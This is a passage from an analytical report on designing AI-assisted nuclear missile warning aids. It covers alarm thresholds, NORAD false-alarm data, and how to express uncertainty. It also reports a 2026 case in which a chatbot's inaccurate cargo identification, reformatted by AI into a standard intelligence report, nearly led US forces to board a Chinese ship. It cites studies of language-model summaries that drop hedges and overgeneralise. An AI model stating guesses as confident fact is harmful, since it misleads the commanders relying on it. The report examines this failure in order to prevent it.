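The high setting makes each alarm more believable but misses one attack in five. The best setting depends on what people do when the alarm sounds. Acting on an alarm is worthwhile when the odds of an attack exceed the harm of acting wrongly divided by the harm of failing to act. Waking an officer for nothing does almost no harm, so very low odds justify it. Launching at a country that hasn't attacked would be among the worst mistakes possible, and a country with submarines at sea can still retaliate after being attacked, so no setting in the table comes close to justifying a launch.

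An aid should therefore have several thresholds, with a low one for showing a track to the watch officer and much higher ones for alerting a commander or moving forces. It should also record every change to them. Crews would be most tempted to lower a threshold in a crisis. Lowering the satellite's threshold from the middle setting to the low one cuts its likelihood ratio from 950 to 99, so a display that still used the old figure would overstate the evidence almost tenfold.

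Requiring two sensors to agree also means missing more attacks. In the worked alarm, it removes 99 per cent of the satellite's false alarms if the radar is independent, but only 90 per cent of attacks trigger both sensors, so the share of missed attacks roughly doubles from 5 to 10 per cent.

*Out of the Loop Again* (2025) raises the possibility that AI could reduce both false alarms and misses. Software could do this by extracting more information from the same data, but not by changing the threshold. A vendor who advertises fewer false alarms should have to show that the new software misses no more launches than the old, because the vendor may only have raised the threshold.

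### What NORAD's records count

Real false-alarm rates are hard to find. The best public series is in *The Probability of Accidental Nuclear War* (Marsh, 1985), a master's thesis by a US Navy lieutenant who obtained the figures from NORAD.

| Year | Routine display conferences | Display conferences on possible threats | Threat assessment conferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1977 | 1,567 | 43 | 0 |
| 1978 | 1,009 | 70 | 2 |
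| 1979 | 1,544 | 78 | 2 |
| 1980 | 3,815 | 149 | 2 |
| 1981 | 2,851 | 186 | 0 |
| 1982 | 3,716 | 218 | 0 |
| 1983 | 3,294 | 255 | 0 |

The totals are 17,796 routine conferences, 999 on possible threats and six threat assessment conferences. The often-repeated figure of 20,784 false warnings for 1977 to 1984 appears to be the total for routine conferences with one more year added.

Most of those conferences were not false alarms. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Defensive Watch* describes a display conference as the normal response to a foreign missile launch, so the system was often correctly detecting a Soviet test. Hart and Goldwater add that some routine conferences followed changes to a sensor's position or settings. Even among the six threat assessment conferences, the one in March 1980 involved real missiles that posed no threat.

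The sixfold rise in possible threats is also poor evidence that the equipment was getting worse. Marsh attributes the increase to more sensitive sensors, more Soviet testing and new rules on when to call a conference. A satellite's false-alarm rate computed from these counts would therefore depend partly on Soviet testing and Pentagon rules.

Computer and communications faults are closer to what most people mean by a false alarm. NORAD spokesmen told Hart and Goldwater that such faults sent out false information perhaps two or three times a year. They had to estimate because nobody had kept records of these incidents before June 1980. An aid should log every false track and its cause from its first day, since its likelihood ratios will depend on that log.

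### Estimates of accidental war

Several researchers have used NORAD's counts to estimate the risk that a false alarm starts a war. Marsh treated the six threat assessment conferences as one false alarm a year. If the president were willing to launch on a warning from one type of sensor, she calculated, an accidental war could come after as little as one year on average. If launching required warnings from two types, an accidental war would require a second false alarm to begin within 27 minutes of the first. The chance of that is 27 divided by the number of minutes in a year, or about 0.00005, which gives an average wait of more than 19,000 years.

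The second figure is reassuring only if false alarms on the two types of sensor are independent, which Marsh assumed. If just one false alarm in a hundred fooled both, the average wait for a double false alarm would be about a century. If half of them did, as with the shared fault in the worked alarm, it would be two years. (A double false alarm also needn't start a war, since the president could still refuse to launch.)

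Wallace, Crissey and Sennott (1986) were much more pessimistic. In *Accidental Nuclear War*, they concluded from NORAD's data that, under a launch-on-warning policy, a false alarm severe enough to trigger an attack would occur in about half of lengthy crises. Marsh had criticised an earlier model by Crissey and Sennott for counting display conferences as false alarms. If the later study did the same, as seems likely, its estimate is probably too high.

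The most careful of these models is Barrett, Baum and Hostetler's *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (2013), which covers mistaken launches by either the United States or Russia. It traces each path from a false alarm to a launch and runs the calculation 10,000 times with different plausible inputs. The average result was a 2 per cent chance of such a launch each year, and the median was 0.9 per cent. Ninety per cent of the results fell between 0.02 and 7 per cent, a 350-fold range.

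That range is wide because there is almost no data for some of the most important inputs. One is the chance that leaders would launch after a serious false warning reached them. The model starts by treating every value from 0 to 100 per cent as equally likely. For calm periods it then adds a single case, the Norwegian rocket of 1995, in which Russia did not launch, and this gives an average chance of one in three. For crises there were no cases to add, so the model keeps its starting assumption. Barrett and colleagues sensibly advise readers to pay more attention to the ranges and trends than to any single figure.

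Lundgren estimated a 34.9 per cent chance that a mishap would have caused nuclear war during the Cold War. Without the disputed Petrov incident, which he counted as a genuine mistake by the Soviet command structure, the estimate drops to 14.6 per cent. If Podvig is right that several layers of review stood above Petrov, the estimate would presumably be lower than 34.9 per cent even with the incident included.

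A display could not honestly give a single probability of attack using a base rate from this literature. One country's mistaken launch is the other's real attack, so a designer could start with Barrett and colleagues' estimate of 2 per cent a year. Giving half of that to each country implies about a 1 in 900,000 chance of a mistaken Russian launch in any hour. If the worked alarm's satellite and an independent radar both indicated an attack, the chance that it was real would be about 9 per cent. The ends of Barrett and colleagues' range would make it anything from 0.1 to 27 per cent. These figures leave out the possibility of a deliberate attack and the state of the world that week.

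### Calibration without attacks

A model is well calibrated if events happen about as often as its stated probabilities imply. To check this, an evaluator collects every case in which the model gave a probability of, say, 80 per cent and counts how often the event occurred. The event should have occurred in about 80 per cent of those cases, and the model's other probabilities should match in the same way.

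When a model gives a 90 per cent chance that a patch of heat is a missile, evaluators can check whether such estimates prove right about 90 per cent of the time. They can do so because countries regularly test missiles and launch satellites, recent wars have added many more examples, and someone eventually establishes what each object was.

Nobody can work out how likely a nuclear missile attack is after an alarm, because no such attack is on record. SIPRI (2024) lists a shortage of good data among the limits on using AI in nuclear forces. Simulated attacks can't fill this gap, because they can't show how often a real alarm will turn out to be an attack.

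NORAD's record does rule out some high estimates. If each of its 999 conferences on possible threats had carried a 0.3 per cent chance of being an attack, there would have been only about a 5 per cent chance that none of them was. An aid that routinely gave 10 per cent in similar conditions would clearly be scoring too high. The record is much less useful for detecting an aid whose scores are too low, because those scores would look accurate until an attack came. Those seven years also included no crisis like the one in 1962, so even the 0.3 per cent figure is a poor guide to a week when war seems close.

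The three inputs in the worked example therefore differ in quality. A command can measure the false-alarm rate if it keeps good records. It can estimate the share of attacks detected from test launches, but the share could be lower in a real attack if the enemy jammed the sensors or fired on a low trajectory that some radars detect later. Peacetime tests of other nuclear equipment raise the same worry, and Hayes argues in *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01* (2026) that Strategic Command's methods may overstate how reliably its weapons and communications would work in a war. The base rate is a judgment because testing cannot measure it.

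A contract can reflect these differences. It could require that, of the objects the aid scores as 90 per cent likely to be missiles, between 85 and 95 per cent turn out to be missiles. The vendor would have to prove this on launches that were not used to develop the model. The contract should not require a calibrated probability of attack, because nobody could check whether the vendor had delivered one.

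## Choosing words, numbers and displays for uncertainty

A commander with only a few minutes can't follow the calculation behind the 0.9 per cent chance of attack in the worked example, so the aid has to show the result as a phrase, a number or a mark on a screen. Intelligence agencies have mostly used phrases, and the results have not been encouraging.

### Verbal scales

In March 1951 an American intelligence estimate called an attack on Yugoslavia that year a "serious possibility". A State Department official asked Sherman Kent, one of the people responsible for the estimate, what odds he had in mind. Kent answered 65 to 35 in favour of an attack, as he recalls in his 1964 essay *Words of Estimative Probability*. This jolted the official, who had assumed much lower odds. Kent then asked the colleagues who had agreed on the wording with him, and they put the chance of an attack at anywhere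 from 20 to 80 per cent.

Kent drew up a chart that gave a number to each of five phrases, from "almost certainly not" (about 7 per cent) to "almost certain" (about 93 per cent). Some colleagues, whom he called the "poets", thought a writer could convey only a general sense of the odds. Kent disliked this attitude but admitted that many readers are poets too and may not notice how carefully a writer has chosen a phrase.

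Charts like Kent's became normal after the intelligence failure over Iraq's weapons in 2003. *Words or numbers?* (Dhami and Mandel, 2021) reports that virtually all the agencies that went on to set rules for expressing probability chose standard phrases. The American scale comes from *Analytic Standards* (2015), also known as Intelligence Community Directive 203, from ODNI, the office that oversees the US intelligence agencies. The British scale, the "probability yardstick", is in the UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025).

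| American term | Range | British term | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | 1–5% | Remote chance | Above 0 to 5% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% | Highly unlikely | 10–20% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% | Unlikely | 25–35% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% | Realistic possibility | 40 to under 50% |
| Likely | 55–80% | Likely or probable | 55–75% |
| Very likely | 80–95% | Highly likely | 80–90% |
| Almost certain | 95–99% | Almost certain | 95 to under 100% |

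NATO's five-step scale defines "highly unlikely" as less than 10 per cent. The British range for the same phrase starts at about 10 per cent, so a British officer and a colleague using NATO's scale could both say "highly unlikely" and mean ranges that don't overlap.

These scales were designed for questions like whether a government will fall, and they don't suit missile warning because they can't distinguish between very small probabilities. In the worked example, the alarm raises the chance of an attack more than 900-fold, from 0.001 per cent to 0.9 per cent. Both figures are a "remote chance" on the British yardstick, and both fall below the bottom of the American scale.

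### What readers hear

Readers also disagree about what the phrases mean. Dhami, Witt and De Werd (2025), in *Visualizing versus verbalizing uncertainty in intelligence analysis*, asked 62 Dutch intelligence analysts and officer cadets to assign percentages to the British terms. The median answer for "remote chance", which should mean 5 per cent at most, was 30 per cent, and individual answers ran from 5 to 65 per cent. The median for "highly unlikely" was 10 per cent, so the group put the two lowest terms in the wrong order.

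These were not native English speakers, and people who use the yardstick every day would presumably do better. But a NATO warning would also reach allied officers who are not native speakers. If a watch officer said "remote chance" to mean 0.9 per cent and a listener took it to mean 30 per cent, the listener would think an attack more than thirty times as likely as the officer did.

David Budescu and colleagues found that readers understood probability phrases from the UN climate panel's reports better when the sentence included the number, as in "very likely (90 per cent chance or greater)", than when they could consult a table of numerical meanings. Budescu's team later got similar results in 24 countries and 17 languages.

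Mandel and Irwin (2021), who summarise that work in *Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities*, also tested whether people still need the word when they have the numeric range. They showed 1,202 people a forecast about civilians in a humanitarian crisis. Each group saw the odds as "likely" or "unlikely", as the word with its NATO range, or as the range alone. Both versions with numbers worked better than the word alone. Adding the word to the range brought no benefit and may even do harm. Mandel and Irwin cite a study of cancer treatment in which people overestimated risks far more when they saw a word like "common" beside "up to 1 in 10" than when they saw the figure alone.

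A display with room for a number should leave the word out, because words also carry advice. *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers* (Collins and Mandel, 2019) found that verbal probabilities convey an implied recommendation more clearly than they convey the probability, and that numbers do the opposite. Kent had similarly worried that calling an important event with a 30 per cent chance "unlikely" would sound more dismissive than the writer intended. The effect would be much worse for a nuclear attack, because "almost no chance" sounds like permission to ignore an alarm that ought to get people's attention.

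A command that insists on expressing uncertainty in words should at least test those words on its own staff. In *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*, Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2015) based scales on how people already use the terms, and readers understood these better than the official scales of American and British intelligence and the UN climate panel. "Probable" is a fairly safe choice, since an early CIA survey, Wark's *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, found general agreement on its meaning but much disagreement about other terms.

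Pictures did no better than words in the Dutch study. Participants saw a chart, without a legend, that used the darkness or thickness of lines to show how probable links between people were. About a fifth took darker lines to mean less likely links. When the same line appeared twice, participants gave the same answer 63 per cent of the time for darkness and 54 per cent for thickness, compared with 84 per cent for words. A legend would explain which way to read the lines, but people would still struggle to tell similar shades of grey apart. Shading is a poor way to show the chance that a missile exists, though it might show roughly where one could land.

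### Likelihood and analytic confidence

In 2007 Michael Hayden, the CIA's director, briefed President Bush on a nuclear reactor that Syria was building at al-Kibar. Analysts were virtually certain that its purpose was military. But Hayden could find no other part of a weapons programme, so he offered the judgment with "low confidence". Bush decided against a strike, because his policy on pre-emption required an imminent threat and low confidence made such a threat hard to show. Friedman and Zeckhauser, in *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision-Making*, use the case to distinguish likelihood from analytic confidence, which is how good the evidence behind a judgment is.

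If Hayden's staff had averaged near-certainty and thin evidence into a single score of "medium", Bush would not have learned that the analysts strongly believed the programme existed but couldn't prove it. Something similar happened before the invasion of Iraq, when published reports did not make clear how far the case for Iraqi weapons rested on Saddam Hussein's past behaviour. The US National Intelligence University (NIU) lists the 2002 estimate on those weapons among the estimates that used confidence language without explaining it.

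Friedman and Zeckhauser argue that "low confidence" is too vague, because it can mean that the evidence is unreliable, that reasonable analysts disagree, or that new information could soon change the answer. They tested how each kind of information affected 223 officials at the National War College, who judged a hostage rescue, a drone strike and a restriction on air travel. All three kinds influenced the officials. Telling them that the assessment could change affected their willingness to wait twice as much as it affected any of their other answers.

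For missile warning, the most useful thing to display is the chance that the assessment will change. A commander can judge whether waiting a few minutes would help from "Radar due in six minutes", but not from "Low confidence".

The American directive forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence. British analysts rate their confidence as high, moderate or low, then state what remains uncertain and, where appropriate, how to reduce that uncertainty. Both rules are sensible. A warning display should show likelihood and evidence in separate fields, each with its own label.

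The two labels should be "chance" and "evidence" because they are plainer than "confidence", which has several meanings. A software vendor's confidence score is usually a model's estimate of how likely it is to be right, while an intelligence analyst who reports high confidence means that the evidence is good. When NORAD repeatedly said in October 1979 that it had "high confidence in the system", it meant that the equipment was working. An aid that displays "confidence: 90%" beside an analyst's "low confidence" will eventually mislead someone.

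### Do numbers push leaders to act?

The British guidance avoids numerical probabilities because most intelligence judgments don't rest on quantitative data, and readers might think the numbers are more precise than they are. A related worry is that leaders will treat a number as scientific and act on it.

*Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser, 2017) found no evidence that numbers make national security officials keener to act. The 407 officials in the study, most of them serving American officers, read about decisions such as a raid to free hostages in Syria, with the odds given in either words or percentages. In one group of 199, support for the raid on a seven-point scale was 5.3 with words and 4.5 with percentages, while support for waiting rose from 3.1 to 4.1. In the other group, percentages made no significant overall difference to support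 for action.

The results are weaker evidence that numbers make officials cautious, because the two versions may not have described the same raid. In the word version, the raid was "unlikely" to hurt or kill civilians. In the number version, the chance was 35 per cent, which is near the middle of the official range for "unlikely". But readers typically take the word to mean about 16 per cent, according to a review that the paper cites, so the officials who saw the number were probably considering a more dangerous raid. This could explain some of their caution. It could also have hidden a small tendency for numbers to make officials less cautious.

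The experiment also used probabilities from about 35 to 95 per cent. Nobody has tested how a president reacts to a 1 per cent chance of a nuclear attack, and "1 per cent" might alarm one person and reassure another.

Officials had more trouble with numbers when they had to produce them. In a second experiment, some officials estimated the truth of statements about world affairs in percentages, while others chose from seven phrases. Those using percentages scored 14 per cent worse for accuracy, mainly because they gave more extreme answers. The difference was not significant among the better-performing half of the officials. Friedman (2025), in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, later found that the format made no meaningful difference among 1,894 officials from more than forty countries, so any loss of accuracy from using percentages is probably small.

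The larger study found that officials were overconfident, a worse problem that affects words and numbers alike. Statements they gave a 90 per cent chance of being true were true 57 per cent of the time, and those they gave a 10 per cent chance were true 32 per cent of the time. About two thirds of the officials would have scored better by answering "50 per cent" to everything. These were quick answers to survey questions, and an earlier study of 1,514 Canadian intelligence forecasts found analysts too cautious, so real assessments may well be better.

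People still have to supply the base rate in the worked alarm example. Officials who are wrong a third of the time when they say "10 per cent" may not be able to tell a 1 in 10,000 chance from a 1 in 100,000 chance, and the answer depends on that difference. A display should give a rounded number, rather than a word that hides this weakness, and indicate how far the number would move if the base rate were wrong. It could show "about 9 in 1,000, possibly 1 or 90" instead of "0.941 per cent", which is falsely precise.

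### Ranges and natural frequencies

A range is useful only if the reader knows where it comes from. During the search for Osama bin Laden, the head of the CIA team put the chance that bin Laden was living in a compound in Abbottabad at 95 per cent. Michael Morell, the agency's deputy director, put it at 60. When President Obama asked why they differed, Morell explained that the counterterrorism staff trusted their methods after a run of successes, while his own work on Iraq's weapons had made him wary of circumstantial evidence. An average of about 78 per cent would have hidden the disagreement, and "60 to 95 per cent" without the explanation would have looked like a margin of error.

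The range in the worked alarm example also comes mostly from disagreement, here about the base rate, and the display should show this. Otherwise a frightened commander may focus on the top of the range and a sceptical one on the bottom, without either knowing that they disagree about the base rate.

A natural frequency expresses a probability as a count of cases, such as "of 1,000 alarms like this, about 9 are attacks". Gerd Gigerenzer and Ulrich Hoffrage showed in 1995 that people are much better at working out what a positive medical test means when they are given counts instead of percentages. The advantage has held up, though a 2017 review by Michelle McDowell and Perke Jacobs found that only about a quarter of people got the right answer even with counts. Those people had to do the arithmetic themselves, whereas the aid does it for the commander, so the benefit on a display is less certain.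 The format is useful here mainly because it shows that the 9 is out of 1,000 alarms, which makes it hard to mistake for the share of attacks that the satellite detects. A figure like "95 per cent" can be misread that way.

"Of 1,000 alarms like this, about 9 are attacks" sounds like a record of 1,000 real alarms, and no such record exists. "Would be attacks" is more honest. The denominator should also stay the same, because a tired person may not see quickly that 1 in 110 and 9 in 1,000 are about equal.

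### Graded alarms

A graded alarm has several levels that show how strong the signal is, rather than just being on or off. In 1988, Robert Sorkin, Barry Kantowitz and Susan Kantowitz tested such alarms with people who performed a tracking task while checking a set of numbers for a signal. The alarm showed how likely a signal was through colour or synthetic speech. Graded alarms could help people divide their attention between the two tasks without necessarily adding to their workload.

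Rebecca Wiczorek and Dietrich Manzey compared graded alarms with on/off ones in 2014, again with people doing two tasks at once. People trusted graded alarms more, complied with them more and performed better on both tasks. Letting people check the raw data improved their response to both kinds of alarm, and this checking took attention away from the other task only with on/off alarms. People did best with graded alarms and access to the data, both of which a watch officer needs. However, these were laboratory tasks, in which real events were far more common than they are in missile warning.

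An on/off alarm discards useful information, as the satellite's invented threshold settings show. Suppose the aid instead sorts signals by the highest threshold they pass, with the base rate still at 1 in 100,000.

| Signal | Share of attacks | False alarms a year | Chance of attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak (passes only the low threshold) | 4% | 79 | 0.004% |
| Medium (passes the worked alarm's threshold) | 15% | 8 | 0.17% |
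| Strong (passes the high threshold) | 80% | 1 | 7% |

In the worked example, the 0.9 per cent chance of attack after an alarm is an average across medium and strong signals. An on/off alarm sounds the same for both, although an attack is more than forty times as likely after a strong signal as after a medium one. Grading the alarm by signal strength does not cause more attacks to be missed, because it uses information that the satellite has already collected.

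People may learn to ignore the lower grades, as they did with unreliable alarms in Bliss's experiment. The weak grade in this example will almost never be an attack, so it should only put a track on the watch officer's screen, silently. Each grade also needs a stated probability and a fixed duty. The US Department of Homeland Security has sorted terrorist threats into "elevated", "intermediate" and "imminent", and Friedman and colleagues point out that none of these corresponds to a clear probability. It isn't obvious that "intermediate" is worse than "elevated".

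### When the number comes from an AI

In *As Confidence Aligns* (2025), Jingshu Li and colleagues found that people's confidence in their own judgments moved towards the confidence an AI displayed, and that this could persist after the AI was gone. Telling people immediately whether they were right weakened the effect. A warning crew can get such feedback on whether an object was a missile, but not on whether an alarm meant a nuclear attack.

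This is harmful when the AI's confidence is miscalibrated. An earlier experiment by Li's group found that people relied too much on an overconfident AI and too little on an underconfident one, and that most had trouble noticing the miscalibration. Warning them about it helped them notice, but they then distrusted the AI so much that their decisions did not improve. Labeling a score as possibly unreliable is therefore a poor substitute for fixing it.

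Fluent text can mislead in the same way, even without a score. Mark Steyvers and colleagues reported in 2025 that people overestimated how often a language model's answers were right, and that longer explanations made them more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. People overestimated less when the wording reflected the model's own uncertainty. If an aid shows a carefully estimated probability above three confidently worded paragraphs, the text may make a commander more confident than the probability justifies.

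Senior officials seem to want a check from outside the AI. *Communicating trust and uncertainty in AI-enriched intelligence* reports that decision-makers were more willing to trust this intelligence when non-AI sources they could interpret supported it. This preference is sound if the other source is independent. The same report recommends that the British body that sets standards for intelligence assessment write guidance on expressing uncertainty when AI has contributed. The March 2025 yardstick guidance does not mention AI.

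An aid should display a model's confidence only for questions whose answers someone later checks, and it should show the model's track record beside the score. An officer who reads "Scored 90 per cent; of the last 200 objects with this score, 168 were missiles" can immediately see that the model is somewhat overconfident. No such record can exist for attacks, so the aid should present the chance of an attack as a calculation from stated assumptions, never as the model's confidence.

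### A display line for the worked alarm

| Format | What it does well | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Phrase from a scale | Easy to say on the telephone | Readers differ widely, and very small chances all sound alike |
| Phrase with a number | Clearer than the phrase alone | No better than the number, and the phrase may distort it |
| Single number | Clear and easy to compare | Hides the assumptions behind it |
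| Range | Shows how far the answer could move | Readers may pick the end they prefer |
| Natural frequency | Says what the number is out of | Can sound like a record of real attacks |
| Shading or line thickness | Quick to take in on a map | Readers judge the steps inconsistently |
| Graded alarm | Directs attention to the strongest signals | People may ignore the lower grades |
| AI confidence score | Useful where records can check it | Users absorb its errors and rarely notice them |

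For the worked alarm, a natural frequency with a range does best, with the state of the evidence in a separate field. If the radar's report is due in six minutes, the line could read:

**CHANCE: of 1,000 alarms like this, about 9 would be attacks (1 to 90, depending on base rate; intelligence staff, 06:00). EVIDENCE: one satellite, five launches; radar due in 6 min.**

An officer can read this aloud in about fifteen seconds, which matters because the shortest presidential briefing lasts thirty seconds. If the aid also grades the signal, the 9 becomes about 2 for a medium signal or 74 for a strong one. The aid should recalculate the figure as soon as the radar's report arrives or is overdue.

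## Keeping doubt in AI-written summaries

A commander who hears the display line for the alarm in the worked example may want a few more sentences explaining it. A language model can write them in seconds, and can as quickly summarize a long intelligence file that nobody on shift has time to read.

AI summaries probably make their readers less sceptical. They tend to leave out details that would have prompted doubt, and readers seem to check them too little. Human writers also leave out such details, though careful ones seem to do so less. Designers can prevent much of the damage by deciding what a summary has to keep.

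### The Chinese ship

In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, a false report circulated in the US military and nearly led US forces to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East. The mistake about the ship's cargo came from a chatbot. Lillis and Cohen (2026) revealed the episode for CNN on 18 September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*.

The report's author, an analyst at US Special Operations Command, had some intelligence about the ship's cargo manifest and asked a chatbot about it. According to ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026), which summarises CNN's account, the chatbot combined open sources with classified intercepts from government databases and wrongly identified the cargo. After that, the analyst had AI write up this answer in the usual format for intelligence reports, and circulated the result.

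US forces began planning to intercept the ship. Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026), which reprints part of CNN's story, shows how many of the four sources gave each detail. Two said that armed personnel were preparing to board, and two said that military planes were in the air. Officials looked harder at the report only just before the operation, discovered that AI had helped to write it, and called off the boarding. One source called the report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war".

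The remark about a war is one anonymous person's opinion, and boarding a ship does not always lead to fighting. Still, an armed boarding of a Chinese ship during another war would have been a very serious step to take because of a chatbot's answer.

Several facts that a designer would want are still unknown:

- Which chatbot the analyst used. It could have been a commercial product or a government system. A former senior official told CNN that the two are not necessarily very different.
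- What the ship was really carrying. CNN could not find out.
- How the chatbot worded its first answer. If it included a "possibly", the second use of AI may have removed it. If the answer was confident from the start, there was no hedge to lose.
- What made officials look again, and whether they were following a procedure or just had a bad feeling about it.

The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* calls the error a hallucination, meaning that the chatbot made up its conclusion. That may be right, but the passages of CNN's story reprinted on Slashdot mention only an inaccurate identification. The chatbot could also have misread a real manifest entry, such as one for a machine part with both civilian and military uses. Someone who checked the finding against the manifest would have had a fair chance of catching either mistake.

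Neither the Pentagon nor Special Operations Command Pacific, where the information about the ship originated, replied to CNN's questions. Within days, Senators Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons asked the defence secretary and the director of national intelligence to give inspectors general unrestricted access to investigate (IANS, *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures*, 2026). The senators want the investigation to cover this case, the American strike at Minab in Iran, and any similar failures that the public hasn't heard about.

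The senators also want standards strong enough that "no disseminated intelligence product contains AI-generated errors". This seems too much to ask, since intelligence reports contained errors long before AI. A more realistic standard would require that readers be able to find errors in the time available.

Even that would need more standardised procedures than the Pentagon now has. *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026) notes that the Pentagon's principles require its AI to be traceable and reliable, but that its organisations use different systems and safety procedures, with no single standard for verifying AI output. CNN's sources said that comparable errors had happened before. The Pentagon office that oversees responsible use of AI had filled only three of its ten posts by February 2026, shortly before the incident, according to *Pentagon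 AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026).

### How a summary loses doubt

A summary has to leave things out, and hedges are easy to cut because a sentence reads well without them. "Five possible launches" becomes "five launches", which is shorter and sounds more competent.

Uwe Peters and Benjamin Chin-Yee measured a closely related problem in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research* (2025). They compared 4,900 summaries by ten language models with the original scientific texts. They looked for three changes: a finding about the people in a study became a claim about people in general, a past-tense result became a present-tense fact, or a description became a recommendation. DeepSeek, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B made such changes in 26 to 73 per cent of cases.

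All three changes would be dangerous in a warning centre. "The radar had detected nothing by 06:43" could become "the radar detects nothing", which would still look current at 06:55. A summary could present a satellite's record in test launches as its record in attacks. And a model that turns descriptions into recommendations could give a commander advice that the designer had kept out of the aid.

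When Peters and Chin-Yee told models to be accurate, the models became about twice as likely to overgeneralise as when they got a plain request for a summary. Developers should therefore not assume that a line in the prompt has solved the problem. The ten models tested are now out of date, and current ones may do better, but in this study the newer models tended to do worse than the older ones. A military command needs to test the model it plans to install. It could mark every hedge in a few hundred old logs and count how many remain in the summaries, still attached to the right claim.

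A summary also merges its sources into one voice, a problem that counting hedges would not catch. In the ship case, the chatbot drew on both public information and secret intercepts. If the claim about nuclear parts came from a public web page, mixing it with intercepts would have given it undeserved authority. Merging can also hide disagreement, as a single probability would have done with the bin Laden intelligence.

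Language models can also lose an odd detail because the usual version is so familiar. In 2025, Google's AI search tool described "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy cat" as a sentence containing every letter of the alphabet. The famous version ends in "dog", and without "dog" the sentence has no d or g. A current model would probably get this right, but this type of error is worrying because odd details, like the 220 missiles that had supposedly landed in June 1980, gave past false alarms away.

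A language model writes its guesses in the same smooth sentences as its best-supported statements. This matters because people overestimate how often a model is right, as Steyvers and colleagues found in their experiments. Participants read a model's answers to test questions, each with an explanation, and estimated the chance that the answer was right. The researchers compared these estimates with the model's internal confidence, the probability it assigned to its own answer.

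The model's internal confidence figure separated right answers from wrong ones better than the participants did, so the system had useful information about doubt that its standard explanations failed to convey. The study used quiz questions and older models, and internal confidence can be wrong. But rewording the explanations to match the internal figure helped, which suggests that summaries can be worded to convey doubt.

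Two studies from 2026, both described in Washington Technology's *The real danger of military AI isn’t killer robots* (2026), suggest that readers don't supply the doubt a summary leaves out. Researchers at Wharton found that people who use language models spend less and less time checking the results, a pattern the researchers call "cognitive surrender". A Princeton paper found that a popular chatbot's default behaviour made people more confident without bringing them closer to the truth, much as if they had seen only evidence that supported their views. Neither study was about warning crews, but a commander who already fears an attack and asks the aid a few worried questions could easily become more certain without good reason.

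A standard report format makes this worse. Officers trust the format because it normally means that an analyst has followed certain steps, and Schuler notes that it apparently made the ship report look like conventional intelligence. Before AI, an analyst who skipped those steps might also have written a sloppy document, which would have warned the reader. AI can produce the format without following any of the steps.

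Finally, the losses compound when people summarise summaries, because people further up can't restore a caveat they never saw. The ship report, for example, had been through AI twice before a commander read it. If each round keeps 90 per cent of the caveats, a figure invented for illustration, 73 per cent remain after three rounds. A claim that started with three caveats then has only a 39 per cent chance of still having all three, if each is lost independently.

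### Human briefers do it too

"Before AI, we always had bad intel officers," Jacquelyn Schneider told Keating. Schneider, a former US Air Force intelligence officer, runs a wargaming programme at Stanford University's Hoover Institution. Schneider describes a bad officer as one who doesn't pass on the uncertainty in the data and may never have asked where the data came from. Schneider thinks AI makes this worse, because it is now much easier to feel confident and much harder to see the sources.

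The evidence mostly supports her. Peters and Chin-Yee also compared the models' summaries with human-written ones, and the odds of a broad generalisation were nearly five times as high for the models. The people in that comparison probably did a little better than an officer would at the end of a night shift, since someone summarising research for publication has more time.

Human briefers also have an advantage the study didn't measure, because a commander can question them. An officer who guessed the ship's cargo would know it was a guess, and would probably admit it if an admiral asked. If the admiral asked a chatbot whether it was sure, its answer might have little to do with how it reached its conclusion.

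One advantage of an AI summariser over an officer is that an engineer can run it on a thousand old logs, find out which caveats it drops, and fix it before anyone relies on it. The command gains this advantage only if it does the testing.

### One log, two summaries

Here is an invented log for the worked alarm, as it might stand two minutes after the satellite has reported all five launches.

| Line | Time | Entry |
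|---|---|---|
| 1 | 06:00 | Intelligence staff: chance of an attack is 1 in 100,000 per hour, but could be 1 in 1,000,000 or 1 in 10,000 |
| 2 | 06:05 | Intelligence staff: enemy missile forces are holding an exercise that they announced last month |
| 3 | 06:30 | Satellite B: off for repairs until 07:15 |
| 4 | 06:41 | Satellite A: one possible launch from the enemy's missile fields |
| 5 | 06:42 | Satellite A: four more possible launches, total five |
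| 6 | 06:42 | Satellite A: equipment check passed |
| 7 | 06:43 | Weather desk: low sun and high cloud over the missile fields, as in two of Satellite A's past false alarms |
| 8 | 06:43 | Radar: working, nothing detected; could not detect missiles from those fields before 06:50 |
| 9 | 06:44 | Aid: Satellite A raises an alarm in 95% of attacks and in 1 of every 1,000 hours without one |
| 10 | 06:44 | Aid: of 1,000 alarms like this, about 9 would be attacks (1 to 90, depending on the base rate); no allowance for the cloud |

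A bad summary could read:

> Satellite A has reported five possible launches from the enemy's missile fields. A minute earlier, it had reported one. The satellite has passed its equipment check and raises an alarm in 95 per cent of attacks. Given its alarm, an attack is about 900 times as likely as it was at 06:00. Enemy missile forces are holding an exercise. Radar could confirm the launches at 06:50 at the earliest.

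Most people who read the summary would think an attack was probably under way, when the chance is about 1 in 100. A program that compared the summary with the log sentence by sentence would find nothing wrong, because every sentence is accurate and the summary keeps the word "possible".

The summary's selection of facts is misleading. It leaves out the cloud, the missing satellite and the 9 in 1,000. It gives the 95 per cent, which readers easily mistake for the chance of an attack, and the 900-fold increase, but not the tiny number that increase started from. "Up from one" sounds like an attack building up, although a single bank of sunlit cloud could have caused all five reports. The exercise sounds more sinister to a reader who doesn't know that the enemy announced it a month ago.

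A summary could just as easily mislead in the other direction. The statements "Radar is working and has detected nothing" and "fewer than 1 in 100 alarms like this would be attacks" are also accurate. But a tired officer who reads them alongside reports of the cloud and the announced exercise may stop paying attention six minutes before the radar could show anything.

A better summary, with the log lines in brackets, could read:

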